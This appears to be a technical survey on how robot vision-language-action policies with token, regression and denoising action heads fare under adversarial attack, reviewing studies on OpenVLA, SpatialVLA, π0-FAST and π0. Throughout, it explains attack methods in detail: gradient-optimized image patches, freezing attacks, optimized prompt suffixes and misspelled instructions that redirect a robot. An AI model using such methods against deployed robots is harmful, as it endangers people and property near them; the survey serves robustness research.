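# Action tokens versus diffusion and flow-matching action heads under adversarial attack

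## Robot policies, their action heads and the attacks considered here

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a much-studied open policy with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 such demonstrations.

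An attacker who can compute how an image-processing network's output depends on each pixel can often find a small change to the image, or a small sticker to place in view, that makes the output badly wrong. With a VLA policy, the wrong output is a movement that the robot carries out.

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies differ in their last stage, the action head, which turns the network's features into an action. Some heads output discrete action tokens, as a language model outputs words. Diffusion and flow-matching heads start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of head affects how easily an attacker can make the robot fail.

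### One control cycle

A robot under such a policy works in a loop, which *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The policy receives an instruction once, at the start. At each query, it uses that instruction and the current images from two or three cameras to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the chunk, the scene changes, and the cameras supply new images for the next query. A single action for a one-armed robot usually consists of seven numbers: three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

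Robots often discard part of each chunk. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested π0 and π0.5 on a simulated robot that executed the first five actions of a chunk and then queried the policy again. The robot moves without using new camera images between queries, so one manipulated image can spoil five actions in a row. But each new query gives the policy a chance to recover. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that π0, running on a real two-armed robot, missed a green pepper and then reached for it again. An attacker who wants the task to fail therefore usually has to keep the policy off course over many queries.

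The original OpenVLA predicts one action per query, at about six queries per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. It uses only the current picture, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out, so an earlier clean picture cannot offset a manipulated one.

### Three kinds of action head

A token head represents movements as discrete tokens. OpenVLA uses a binning tokenizer, which divides each of the seven action dimensions into 256 intervals of equal width, with one token per interval. The intervals cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen them. These tokens replace the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model at the policy's core. At each query, the network scores the possible tokens and picks one, repeating until it has one for each dimension.

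Because the policy chooses among discrete tokens, its action changes in jumps. A manipulated image does not change the action until a different token scores highest, and even then the effect may be negligible. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the distance between neighbouring intervals at about 0.007, so an attacker gains little by shifting the choice one interval and has to make the network prefer a distant one.

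Other token heads divide movement differently. *SpatialVLA* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the intervals narrow where movements are common and wide where they are rare, and merges dimensions so that three tokens describe one action. The FAST tokenizer (*FAST*, 2025), used by the policy π0-FAST, compresses a whole chunk at once. It rewrites each dimension's path over time as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations (a discrete cosine transform), rounds away the small components, and packs the rest into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which language models use to merge frequent letter sequences. Older tokenizers encode each moment separately (*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, 2026). A wrong FAST token can therefore change the movement across the whole chunk, while a wrong OpenVLA token directly changes one number at one moment.

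A regression head outputs actions as continuous numbers instead of tokens from a vocabulary. To build OpenVLA-OFT, Kim, Finn and Liang replaced OpenVLA's token output layer with a small network that converts the internal features directly into these numbers. They trained it to minimise the average absolute difference from the demonstrated action, and changed the decoding so that one pass through the model produces the whole chunk of actions. The same picture and instruction always give the same action, and a slight change to the picture changes the action slightly, without having to cross a threshold.

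A denoising head starts with random numbers in the shape of an action chunk and corrects them repeatedly until they form a usable movement. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) does this by diffusion, in 20 steps. Its main network processes the images once, and a small three-layer head then runs all 20 steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way. *π0* (2024) uses flow matching instead, normally in ten steps, and only its starting noise is random. At each step, a learned function called the velocity field gives the direction in which to move the noisy chunk. A second set of weights, the action expert, computes this field. *π0.5* (2025) keeps this arrangement and mainly changes how the step number enters the calculation.

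The action expert uses the picture at each of the ten steps, so a manipulated picture can influence all of them. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the action expert as a smaller network that reads intermediate results stored by the main network. The random starting noise makes an attack harder, because the attacker cannot know in advance which noise the robot will draw, and a change to the picture that ruins the action for one draw may do less damage with another.

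Designers did not choose these heads with attackers in mind. Ghosh and colleagues compared three versions of a small Octo model on a real robot arm and measured 83% success with diffusion, 35% with regression and 18% with discrete tokens. The gaps were much smaller on OpenVLA, a larger network. Kim, Finn and Liang gave it each type of head in turn, with the same chunk length and parallel decoding, and success in simulation averaged 90.2% with tokens, 95.3% with regression and 95.4% with diffusion. On that network, denoising had no visible advantage over regression in undisturbed tasks, and these results do not show whether it has one under attack.

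One policy can also contain two heads. The successor model in *π*0.6* (2025) learns to predict FAST tokens and, at the same time, to generate continuous actions by flow matching. Its action expert does not receive the tokens. For such a model, "type of head" refers to the head whose output the robot executes.

The table lists the policies that recur in the attack studies. A third-person camera films the scene from outside, and a wrist camera is mounted on the arm. PaliGemma is a vision-language model that combines the image encoder SigLIP with the language model Gemma.

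| Policy | Action head | Backbone | Parameters | Cameras | Actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | token (256 intervals per dimension) | SigLIP and DINOv2 image encoders, Llama 2 | 7 billion | third-person | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | same as OpenVLA | 7 billion | third-person, wrist optional | 8 on LIBERO |
| SpatialVLA | token (adaptive intervals) | PaliGemma 2 | 3.5 billion | third-person | 4 |
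| π0-FAST | token (FAST tokenizer) | PaliGemma | about 3 billion | third-person and wrist on LIBERO | a whole chunk, in a varying number of tokens |
| Octo | denoising (diffusion, 20 steps) | own transformer, T5 text encoder | 27 or 93 million, plus text encoder | third-person and wrist | several |
| π0 | denoising (flow matching, 10 steps) | PaliGemma and action expert | about 3.3 billion | two or three; third-person and wrist on LIBERO | 50 |
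| π0.5 | denoising (flow matching, 10 steps) | PaliGemma and action expert | about 3.3 billion | several | 50 |

OpenVLA and π0, the pair that researchers compare most readily, differ in every column of the table. If π0 survives an attack that defeats OpenVLA, the reason may be the action head, the different image encoders, or the second camera, since a patch in one camera's view leaves the other image clean. Two other pairs allow a fairer comparison. OpenVLA-OFT shares OpenVLA's backbone, though it also predicts longer chunks and often uses a wrist camera. π0 and π0-FAST start from the same PaliGemma model and both take several images, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes, but π0 adds the action expert. Every policy in the table except Octo contains a SigLIP encoder, so an attack on that encoder could in principle affect policies with either token or denoising heads.

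The entries also vary between versions of the same policy. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* uses a version of π0.5 with chunks of 32 actions, and Kim and colleagues lengthened OpenVLA-OFT's chunks to 25 actions for a two-armed robot. An attack result therefore applies to a particular trained version (a checkpoint) and can be extended to other versions of the policy only with some caution.

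### Gradient attacks and what they assume

Training a network involves calculating how a small change to each weight would alter its error. An attacker can use the same method, with the weights fixed, to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the robot's action. These sensitivities are called the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's weights and can compute this gradient exactly.

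The standard method is projected gradient descent, which repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x* is the clean picture, δ is the change the attacker adds, and *L* is the attack objective, which grows as the policy's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases *L*. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The clip operation then limits each value's total change from the original to ε. In practice the attacker also keeps the result within the range of valid colours. Although the method is called gradient descent, here it moves up the gradient because the attacker wants to increase *L*.

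The L-infinity budget, ε, limits how much any single colour value can change, but not how many values can change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets every value in the picture shift by up to a tenth of the full range.

The attacker chooses *L*, and much of the later disagreement comes from that choice. Against a token head, *L* can measure how improbable the correct token has become. Against a denoising head, *L* can be an endpoint loss, which measures how far the final action moves, or a velocity loss, which measures how far the velocity field moves at chosen steps. Projected gradient descent finds only the harmful images that the gradient leads it to. If the gradient is near zero or mostly noise, the search stalls, and a fragile policy can look robust.

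Attacks also differ in how they alter the camera picture. A per-frame perturbation changes the whole picture slightly and is recomputed at every query. The attacker therefore needs access to the video stream inside the robot's software, and enough computing power to finish before the next movement is due. A universal patch covers a small area with arbitrary colours. The attacker computes it once, in advance, from many recorded pictures and uses it unchanged in every scene, so it could be a printed sticker. Tae and Lee optimized theirs over 696 wrist-camera pictures in 500 iterations. Their smaller patch covered 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about 2% of the area. Wang and colleagues randomly sheared and rotated their patch during optimization so that it would still work when a real camera saw it at an angle.

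A perturbation budget of 0.1 over the whole image and an unrestricted patch on 2% of it limit the attacker in different ways, and neither limit can be converted into the other. If a denoising policy withstands a patch and a token policy fails under a per-frame perturbation, those results therefore don't show which policy is more robust.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one policy and uses it on another. The two policies can be nearly alike or very different. Wang and colleagues call it transfer when a patch from one trained version of OpenVLA works on another version with the same architecture and token head. Tae and Lee use the term for a patch computed on π0 and tried on π0.5, which has different weights and a partly different design. The difference is greater still when a patch is transferred from a policy with a token head to one with a denoising head.

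Random disturbances differ from optimized attacks. Guo and colleagues exposed policies to 17 kinds of disturbance, including dead pixels, motion blur, reworded instructions and external forces on the robot. Most of these arise in ordinary operation and are not computed from the target's gradient. A policy can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has optimized, because random noise is unlikely to fall in a harmful direction. As a control, Wang and colleagues tested a patch of pure noise, which raised OpenVLA's average failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. An optimized patch has to raise the failure rate clearly more than that before its effect can be attributed to the optimization.

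Some attacks tamper with the policy itself instead of its input images. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, flipped individual bits in the stored weights, and other researchers have planted hidden triggers during training. These attacks need access to the robot's memory or training data, so they pose a different threat from a sticker on a table. They are still relevant to comparing action heads, because a disturbance inside the network also has to pass through the action head.

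### LIBERO and the attack success rate

Most of the studies measure failure on LIBERO, a benchmark that simulates a Franka Emika Panda arm. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot should achieve, and Long contains tasks with many steps. Each suite comes with 500 demonstrations, which developers use to fine-tune a policy before testing it.

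The policies' success rates differ even without an attack. In results collected by Kim and colleagues, average success was 75.1% for Octo, 76.5% for OpenVLA, 85.5% for π0-FAST, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera. Qu and colleagues reported 78.1% for SpatialVLA. Long is the hardest suite, where OpenVLA completes 53.7% of episodes and π0 completes 85.2%.

These gaps matter because "attack success rate" has two common meanings. Wang and colleagues report the failure rate, which is 1 minus the success rate under attack. On that measure, an attack with no effect scores 23.5% against OpenVLA, and 46.3% on the Long suite. Tae and Lee report the drop in success rate as a fraction of the clean success rate, so an attack with no effect scores zero.

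An attack that makes each policy fail on half the tasks it could otherwise do would lower OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to about 38% and π0's from 94.2% to about 47%. The relative drop would be 50% for both, but the failure rate would be 62% for OpenVLA and 53% for π0, making the token policy appear nine points easier to attack. The two measures agree when an attack defeats nearly every task. The choice between them matters most for attacks that only partly succeed, and comparisons of action heads often depend on those.

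The relative drop can also be negative. Tae and Lee obtained −2.2% on the Long suite when they tried a small π0 patch on π0.5, so the robot did slightly better with the patch than without it. They ran 100 episodes per suite for each trained patch, so one episode changes the success rate by one percentage point, and differences of a few points can be due to chance. Wang and colleagues ran 500 episodes per suite. They also counted an episode as failed once it exceeded the longest duration in the training data, so an attack can cause a failure by only slowing the robot down.

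Clean success rates also vary between studies. π0 succeeded in 95.0% of Tae and Lee's undisturbed episodes but in only 57% to 70% of undisturbed episodes in the bit-flip experiments. Gao and colleagues explain that they used small and varying subsets of tasks, and they compare each attack with a clean run on the same subset. Comparing a failure rate from one paper with a clean success rate from another can suggest an effect that neither team measured.

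Some researchers therefore also measure the change in the action. Wang and colleagues introduced the normalized action discrepancy, which is the distance between the attacked action and a reference action, divided by the largest possible distance from that reference. They use the demonstrated action in the dataset as the reference, whereas Tae and Lee use the action that the policy produces on the same picture without the attack. Tae and Lee's version isolates the effect of the patch because it excludes errors that the policy makes anyway.

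### The question in two parts

One question is whether policies with token heads are easier to attack than policies with denoising heads when the backbone, cameras and training are the same. Another is whether a denoising head withstands an attack because harmful images are rare or because the attacker failed to find them. Researchers call the second possibility gradient masking, where the policy looks robust because the attacker's gradient is useless. They usually check for it with an adaptive attack, which is designed around how the specific target works.

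Guo and colleagues found π0 more robust than OpenVLA and π0-FAST and suggested that its action head was the reason. Tae and Lee call this robustness "largely illusory" and attribute it to earlier attacks that overlooked the denoising steps.

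## Attacks on policies that output action tokens

Most early attacks on VLA policies targeted OpenVLA. Its token head blocks the attacker's gradient at one point, and attackers have two standard ways to get around this. Both depend on details of the binning tokenizer that other token heads do not share, so results on OpenVLA do not necessarily extend to SpatialVLA or π0-FAST.

### From scores to a movement

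OpenVLA scales each action dimension so that its usual range runs from −1 to 1. For each dimension, the network computes one score, called a logit, for each of the 256 intervals. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The policy picks the most probable interval (argmax). A decoder then replaces the interval's number, $k$, with the interval's midpoint, $c_k = -1 + (2k-1)/256$, and converts the result to the robot's units. Neighbouring midpoints are 2/256 apart, or about 0.008.

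Suppose the correct token for forward movement is number 154, which decodes to 0.199. If a manipulated image changes the token to 155, the arm receives 0.207, a difference of 0.4 millimetres if the range from −1 to 1 represents ten centimetres of travel. If the attack instead produces token 1, which decodes to −0.996, the arm moves backwards at nearly full speed. Both errors change one token, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the damage.

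### Where the gradient stops

A slight change to the logits almost never changes which one is largest. The derivative of the decoded action with respect to every logit is therefore zero, except when two tokens tie for the largest logit and the action jumps. Projected gradient descent on the decoded action would have a gradient of zero and stay where it started. This is a simple case of gradient masking, and an attacker can easily avoid it by targeting the logits, which change smoothly with the image.

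One way round argmax is to use the cross-entropy of the correct token *y*, which grows as that token becomes less probable:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. *OpenVLA* describes training with the same loss, computed only on the action tokens, so the attacker maximizes the loss that training minimizes.

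The other way is to replace the single chosen value with an average of all the interval values, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \sum_k p_k c_k, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(c_k - s)$$

The two gradients push the logits in different directions. Suppose token 154 has a probability of 0.6, token 155 has 0.3 and token 1 has 0.1. An attacker who increases the cross-entropy lowers the logit of token 154 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the push towards the harmless token 155 is three times as strong as the push towards token 1. The weighted average here is 0.082, and its gradient also depends on the size of the movement each token represents. An attacker who uses this gradient to make the arm go backwards raises the logit of token 1 with a weight of 0.108 and lowers those of tokens 154 and 155 with weights of 0.070 and 0.038.

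The average is only a proxy for the movement, though. In this example it has fallen to 0.082, but the robot still carries out 0.199 because token 154 is still the most probable.

OpenVLA also generates its seven tokens in order, and each token influences the ones after it. An attacker can compute the loss with the correct or desired tokens filled in at the earlier positions, a method called teacher forcing. When the robot runs, the policy instead continues from the tokens it has already generated, so one wrong token can change the later ones in ways the attacker did not calculate.

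In practice, the gradient through the logits works well. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares a one-step gradient attack with ten-step projected gradient descent on OpenVLA controlling a simulated Google robot. On three tasks, the one-step attack changed the success rate by −5, +6.7 and −35 percentage points, and the ten-step attack changed it by −20, −20 and −45 points. The ten-step attack did more harm on all three, which suggests that the gradient is not mostly noise. On a fourth task, picking up a drink can, OpenVLA succeeded in only 10% of episodes without an attack, and the ten-step attack raised its success rate by 33 points. The paper excludes this task from its comparison because the attack apparently disrupted an error that the policy habitually made.

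### Three objectives for a patch on OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues turned these two approaches into three attack objectives and optimized a universal patch for each.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes each attacked dimension towards whichever end of its range lies farther from the correct action. If *s* is the weighted average for dimension *i* and *f* is that far end, the attacker minimises

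$$L_{UADA} = \sum_i (s_i - f_i)^2$$

averaged over many recorded pictures.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) treats the three position numbers as an arrow in space. With **a** for the attacked movement and **y** for the correct one, the loss is

$$L_{UPA} = \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

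Minimising the first term turns the arrow away from the correct direction, and minimising the second moves its tip away from the correct position. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2 after a search on OpenVLA.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) uses cross-entropy to push the policy towards a token the attacker chooses. In the main experiments, the chosen value was 0, which means no movement along the attacked axis.

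As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also ran UMA, a plain cross-entropy attack that only makes the correct token less probable. Their patches covered 5% of the image. According to the paper's supplement, training ran for 2,000 iterations with 50 inner updates each. They computed the patches on the OpenVLA version fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite and tested them on all four suites, each with its own version of OpenVLA. The table gives the averages, with the normalized action discrepancy on the attacked dimensions in the last column.

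| Objective | Attacked dimensions | Failure rate | Action discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | none | 23.5% | – |
| UMA | x | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| UMA | x, y, z | 99.5% | 11.4% |
| UADA | x | 99.8% | 21.0% |
| UADA | x, y, z | 100% | 17.9% |
| UPA | x, y, z | 89.7% | 14.5% |
| TMA, target 0 | x, y, z | 100% | – |

The plain cross-entropy attack ignores the distance between tokens, yet it made OpenVLA fail as often as UADA did, because its discrepancy of 14.1%, repeated at every step, is enough to make nearly every task fail. For a correct action near zero, the largest possible deviation is about 1, so 14.1% corresponds to roughly 0.14, or 18 intervals. Part of that is OpenVLA's ordinary error, but the patch clearly did more than replace tokens with their neighbours.

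UADA's objective, which is built around the order of the intervals, helps most when the patch has to carry over from one version of OpenVLA to another. Wang and colleagues computed a second set of patches on the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in LIBERO. With only the x-axis under attack, the cross-entropy patch produced failure rates of 60.8% on the Object suite and 64.8% on Goal, while UADA reached 98.8% and 92.6%.

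Under TMA, holding any one of the three position numbers at 0 produced failure rates above 99%, while holding the rotation around the x-axis at 0 produced 67.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks, such as grasping a bowl, do not need this rotation, so the policy can lose control of it and still succeed. They also tried other targets for position along the x-axis. Targets of 0.5 and −0.5 led to failure rates of 82.5% and 87.8%, and targets of 1 and −1 led to 78.4% and 74.2%. The predicted value was 0.05 to 0.13 away from the target on average. A patch can thus set one of OpenVLA's numbers fairly precisely, and targets for large movements caused fewer task failures than a target of no movement.

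On a real UR10e arm, Wang and colleagues' UADA patch made OpenVLA fail 43% of the tasks it had completed without the patch. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* credits the same team with a different result, in which changes of 16/255 to the whole image cut success from 95% to below 5%. That 2026 paper seems to have misattributed the result, since Wang and colleagues attacked with patches and their OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of episodes without an attack.

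### Choosing an action through the instruction

Because action tokens belong to the same vocabulary as words, attacks on chatbots can also be used against OpenVLA. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used attack on language models, adds a string of tokens to the prompt and searches for the string that makes a chosen reply most probable. In each round, it uses the gradient to rank possible token replacements, tries the promising ones and keeps the best. To attack OpenVLA, an attacker can choose seven action tokens as the reply and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

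In 2025, Jones and colleagues introduced an attack, now known as RoboGCG, that adds optimized text to the policy's prompt. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added text drove OpenVLA to chosen actions and kept producing them as the camera image changed. The optimization matters for that kind of control. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports that a robot policy grasped badly and let go too early when random code-like strings followed its instruction, but the strings did not determine which mistake it made.

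A denoising head outputs no action-token probabilities for an attacker to raise, so a text attack on it needs a loss defined on continuous movements.

### Freezing the robot

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to make the policy output a single token that stops the robot, whatever instruction it receives. The attack perturbs the whole image, changing each colour value by up to 4/255. The target on OpenVLA was a special "do nothing" token. On SpatialVLA and a third policy, it was the end-of-sequence token, which cuts off the action chunk.

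The attacker in their scenario knows the policy's weights but not the user's wording. An image optimized for one instruction may fail with another, so the method alternates between two searches. The inner search starts from 20 instructions and replaces influential words with synonyms, keeping a replacement if it makes the stop token less probable. The outer search then changes the picture so that the stop token becomes probable under all of these resistant instructions:

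$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{p^\ast}\;\sum_{p^\ast} L\big(F(x',p^\ast),\,\text{freeze}\big)$$

Here *x'* is the changed picture, *p\** ranges over the reworded instructions, *F* is the policy and *L* is the cross-entropy of the stop token. The inner search does not preserve meaning, and it turned "put the bowl on the scale" into "put the bowl on the see cable car". Such rewordings still help the picture work with a wide range of texts.

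Attacks that used more reference instructions were much more effective. On SpatialVLA, the share of pictures that froze the policy rose from 22.0% with one instruction to 73.3% with 20. On OpenVLA, it was 17.0% for ordinary projected gradient descent with one instruction and 92.0% for the same kind of attack with 20, even without the inner search.

### Tokens that cover more than one number

SpatialVLA and π0-FAST also choose discrete tokens, but a token in either policy does not stand for one number on one axis.

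Qu and colleagues built SpatialVLA's tokens from the statistics of its training data. They express each change in position as a direction, given by two angles, and a distance. They fit a bell curve to each of these quantities and divide its range into intervals of equal probability. If a quantity had a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero and 16 intervals, the intervals next to zero would be 0.03 wide and the outermost ones 0.69 wide. Each combination of two angle intervals and one distance interval defines a cell in space with its own token. Rotation works the same way, and two more tokens open and close the gripper. The vocabulary has 8,194 tokens, and a chunk of four actions uses 12 tokens.

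One wrong SpatialVLA token can change both the direction and the distance of a movement. The tokens are not ordered from one extreme to the other, so UADA's weighted average of token numbers cannot be applied directly. An attacker would have to average the spatial positions of the cells that the tokens represent.

The FAST tokenizer scales the actions to the range from −1 to 1, applies a cosine transform, multiplies the strength of each resulting wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. For a chunk of four forward movements, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the transform with the standard normalisation gives 0.5, −0.092, 0 and 0.038. Multiplying and rounding give 5, −1, 0 and 0. The first number represents the average movement, the second a slow rise, and the last two faster changes, of which the only one present, 0.038, was rounded to 0. Decoding gives 0.18, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.32, close to the original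 path.

If an attack turns the 5 into a 6, each of the four movements increases by 0.05, or about six OpenVLA intervals. A change to one of the later numbers would make the path wobble without changing its average. *FAST* puts the slow waves of all dimensions at the start of the sequence because the robot moved more stably when the policy predicted the overall shape first. An attack on the early tokens therefore affects where the arm goes more than an attack on later ones.

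Byte-pair encoding then packs these whole numbers into tokens. The original tokenizer has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, while *SCALE* (2026) reports 2,048 for π0-FAST. One token can stand for several wave strengths in several dimensions, and its effect depends on its position in the sequence. If a wrong token stands for fewer numbers than the right one, every later number shifts to the wrong place.

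A changed token can also have no effect. *TOAST* (2026) points out that FAST can split the same series of numbers into tokens in different ways. The numbers 5, −1, 0 and 0 could be grouped as (5, −1) and (0, 0), or as (5) and (−1, 0, 0), if the vocabulary contains all four groups. An attack that only makes the expected tokens less probable could therefore push the policy to a different tokenization of the same movement. A wrong token in OpenVLA shifts a number by at least 0.008, but one in π0-FAST may not change the movement.

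### The same attacks on three tokenizers

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) tested these attacks on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST in LIBERO. The table gives the paper's averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Attack | Counted as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | task fails | 100% | 39.45% | not run |
| UPA | task fails | 94.15% | 43.55% | not run |
| TMA | task fails | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
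| FreezeVLA | arm stays still | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| Projected gradient descent | arm stays still | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
| RoboGCG | arm stays still | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that, of the three, OpenVLA is the most vulnerable and π0-FAST the most robust. They attribute the difference to the action tokenizer and regard simple binning as the weakness.

The failure rates in the first three rows include tasks that the policy would have failed anyway. SpatialVLA fails 21.9% of undisturbed episodes in Qu and colleagues' tests, so TMA's 54.65% is a 42% relative drop in success, and UADA's 39.45% is a 22% drop. For π0-FAST, the result depends on the version. *FASTer* (2025) lists one with 85.5% average success and another with 94.2%, which would make TMA's relative drop 12% or 20%. On the Long suite, TMA's failure rate of 42.8% is only three points above the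 first version's ordinary rate of 39.8%, but almost 30 points above the second's 13.2%. These clean rates come from other teams' checkpoints, so the corrections are approximate. They all widen the gap between OpenVLA, the easiest target, and the other policies, because OpenVLA had no successful episodes under TMA and its relative drop is therefore 100% whatever its clean rate.

The 24 results for individual suites in the FreezeVLA and projected gradient descent rows exactly match those in Wang, Li and colleagues' earlier paper, and the two papers share authors, so these rows are not new evidence. The third policy is labelled π0 in the earlier paper, but it was probably π0-FAST, as Li and colleagues label it, because the attack works through an end-of-sequence marker, which a flow-matching head does not produce. The earlier paper's figures are the share of pictures that freeze the policy,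 but Li and colleagues describe the same figures as the share of trials in which the arm never moves.

That origin also explains the low scores for projected gradient descent. Li and colleagues call it a weak baseline, but their experiment optimized the image for one instruction and tested it with another. The 17% on OpenVLA therefore measures how well a freezing attack transfers to new wording, not how well OpenVLA withstands ordinary projected gradient descent. Random noise froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two policies, so part of OpenVLA's score in these rows reflects a tendency to output the "do nothing" token.

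RoboGCG's score of zero on π0-FAST means only that no attack kept the arm still throughout a trial, which was Li and colleagues' criterion for success. If the added text made the robot knock over the bowl, the attack counted as a failure. The target output may also have been harder to match on π0-FAST, which uses a token sequence of varying length, whereas OpenVLA uses seven tokens for one action and SpatialVLA uses 12 for a chunk of actions.

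### Whether binning is the weakness

Li and colleagues' grouping of the policies weakens their explanation. They count SpatialVLA among the policies with a binning tokenizer, which is why they could run UADA and UPA on it. Yet RoboGCG falls from 79% on OpenVLA to 7% on SpatialVLA, a larger drop than from SpatialVLA to π0-FAST. If binning itself were the weakness, SpatialVLA's result should have been closer to OpenVLA's.

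The low scores for UADA and UPA on SpatialVLA could come from its use of cells instead of OpenVLA's equal intervals on separate axes, but they could also come from the attacks being a better fit for OpenVLA. Li and colleagues followed the released implementations, which Wang and colleagues had written and tuned for one axis per token. On SpatialVLA, an objective that treats token numbers as positions along an axis can push the policy towards a token with a distant number but a similar movement. On π0-FAST, the mismatch was so large that Li and colleagues did not run either attack, so the two objectives provide no evidence about how robust FAST tokens are.

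TMA suits all three tokenizers better, because cross-entropy towards a chosen token sequence does not require the tokens to have an order. Its scores still fall from 100% to 54.65% and 24.75%, which is the paper's best evidence of a real difference between the policies. The tokenizer is only one possible cause, because the three policies also differ in backbone, cameras and chunk length, and SpatialVLA combines overlapping predictions.

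FreezeVLA's results show how much a robustness ranking can depend on the perturbation budget. At 1/255, the attack had almost no effect on SpatialVLA. At 4/255, SpatialVLA looked more robust than OpenVLA, freezing in 73.3% of cases compared with 95.4%, and Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to the tokenizer. At 8/255, SpatialVLA froze in more than 95% of cases on average, so a modest increase in the budget removed the advantage.

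A fair test of the tokenizer's effect on robustness would train the same backbone with different tokenizers and attack each version with a suitable loss. Qu and colleagues trained such a pair by replacing SpatialVLA's cells with 256 equal intervals, but they measured success on two tasks without adversarial attacks. The cells raised average success by 42.1 points under standard conditions and by 36.5 points when lighting, textures and camera position varied. The gain was no larger under varied conditions, so there is no sign of a separate benefit for robustness.

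The experiment on a real robot is also inconclusive. Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch from the simulation and placed it in front of a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. The robot failed in 42.5% of trials, more than the simulated average of 24.75%. However, another π0-FAST policy, which they trained for the same robot with a hidden trigger, failed in 40% of trials when the trigger was absent. If the policy in the patch experiment was about as reliable, the patch added very little to the failure rate.

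### Later attacks that fit FAST tokens

Attacks can avoid having to give each FAST token a numerical value by using the policy's own output as the target. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with TRACO, the method they present in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. They run the policy with the user's instruction and a manipulated picture, and record the situations the robot reaches. For each situation they select, they give the same policy the clean picture with the attacker's instruction and store its output. They then adjust the manipulation so that the policy produces the stored output when given the user's instruction.

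For a token head, the loss is the cross-entropy of the stored tokens with teacher forcing. The target is always a sequence the policy itself would produce, so the attacker does not need to know which waves a token represents. Ye and colleagues apply the method to a policy with FAST tokens and to others with regression and flow-matching heads, using squared error instead of cross-entropy for continuous outputs. They report that updating the targets during the attack improved success across the policies they tested. They count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, a much stricter standard than making it fail the user's task.

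Their work also shows that a good match on recorded pictures can be misleading. In one scene, three manipulations optimized on a fixed recording matched the desired actions more closely than TRACO's did. All three failed when the robot ran, because small deviations led it to situations that the recording did not contain. Changing a token may not change the robot's movement, and even a low loss on tokens or movements does not guarantee control over the robot.

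Puthumanaillam and colleagues take a similar approach to text. They compare the decoded movements that different instructions produce, so the search does not depend on how the policy represents an action. The changed instruction must stay close to the original and cannot mention the attacker's goal. One of their examples is "put the bowl on the staove", a misspelling intended to send the bowl to a plate. They tested the attack on nine architectures, including discrete-token, flow-matching and diffusion policies, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of them. RoboGCG's sharp drop from OpenVLA to the other two policies is therefore weak evidence that text attacks in general depend on a binning tokenizer.

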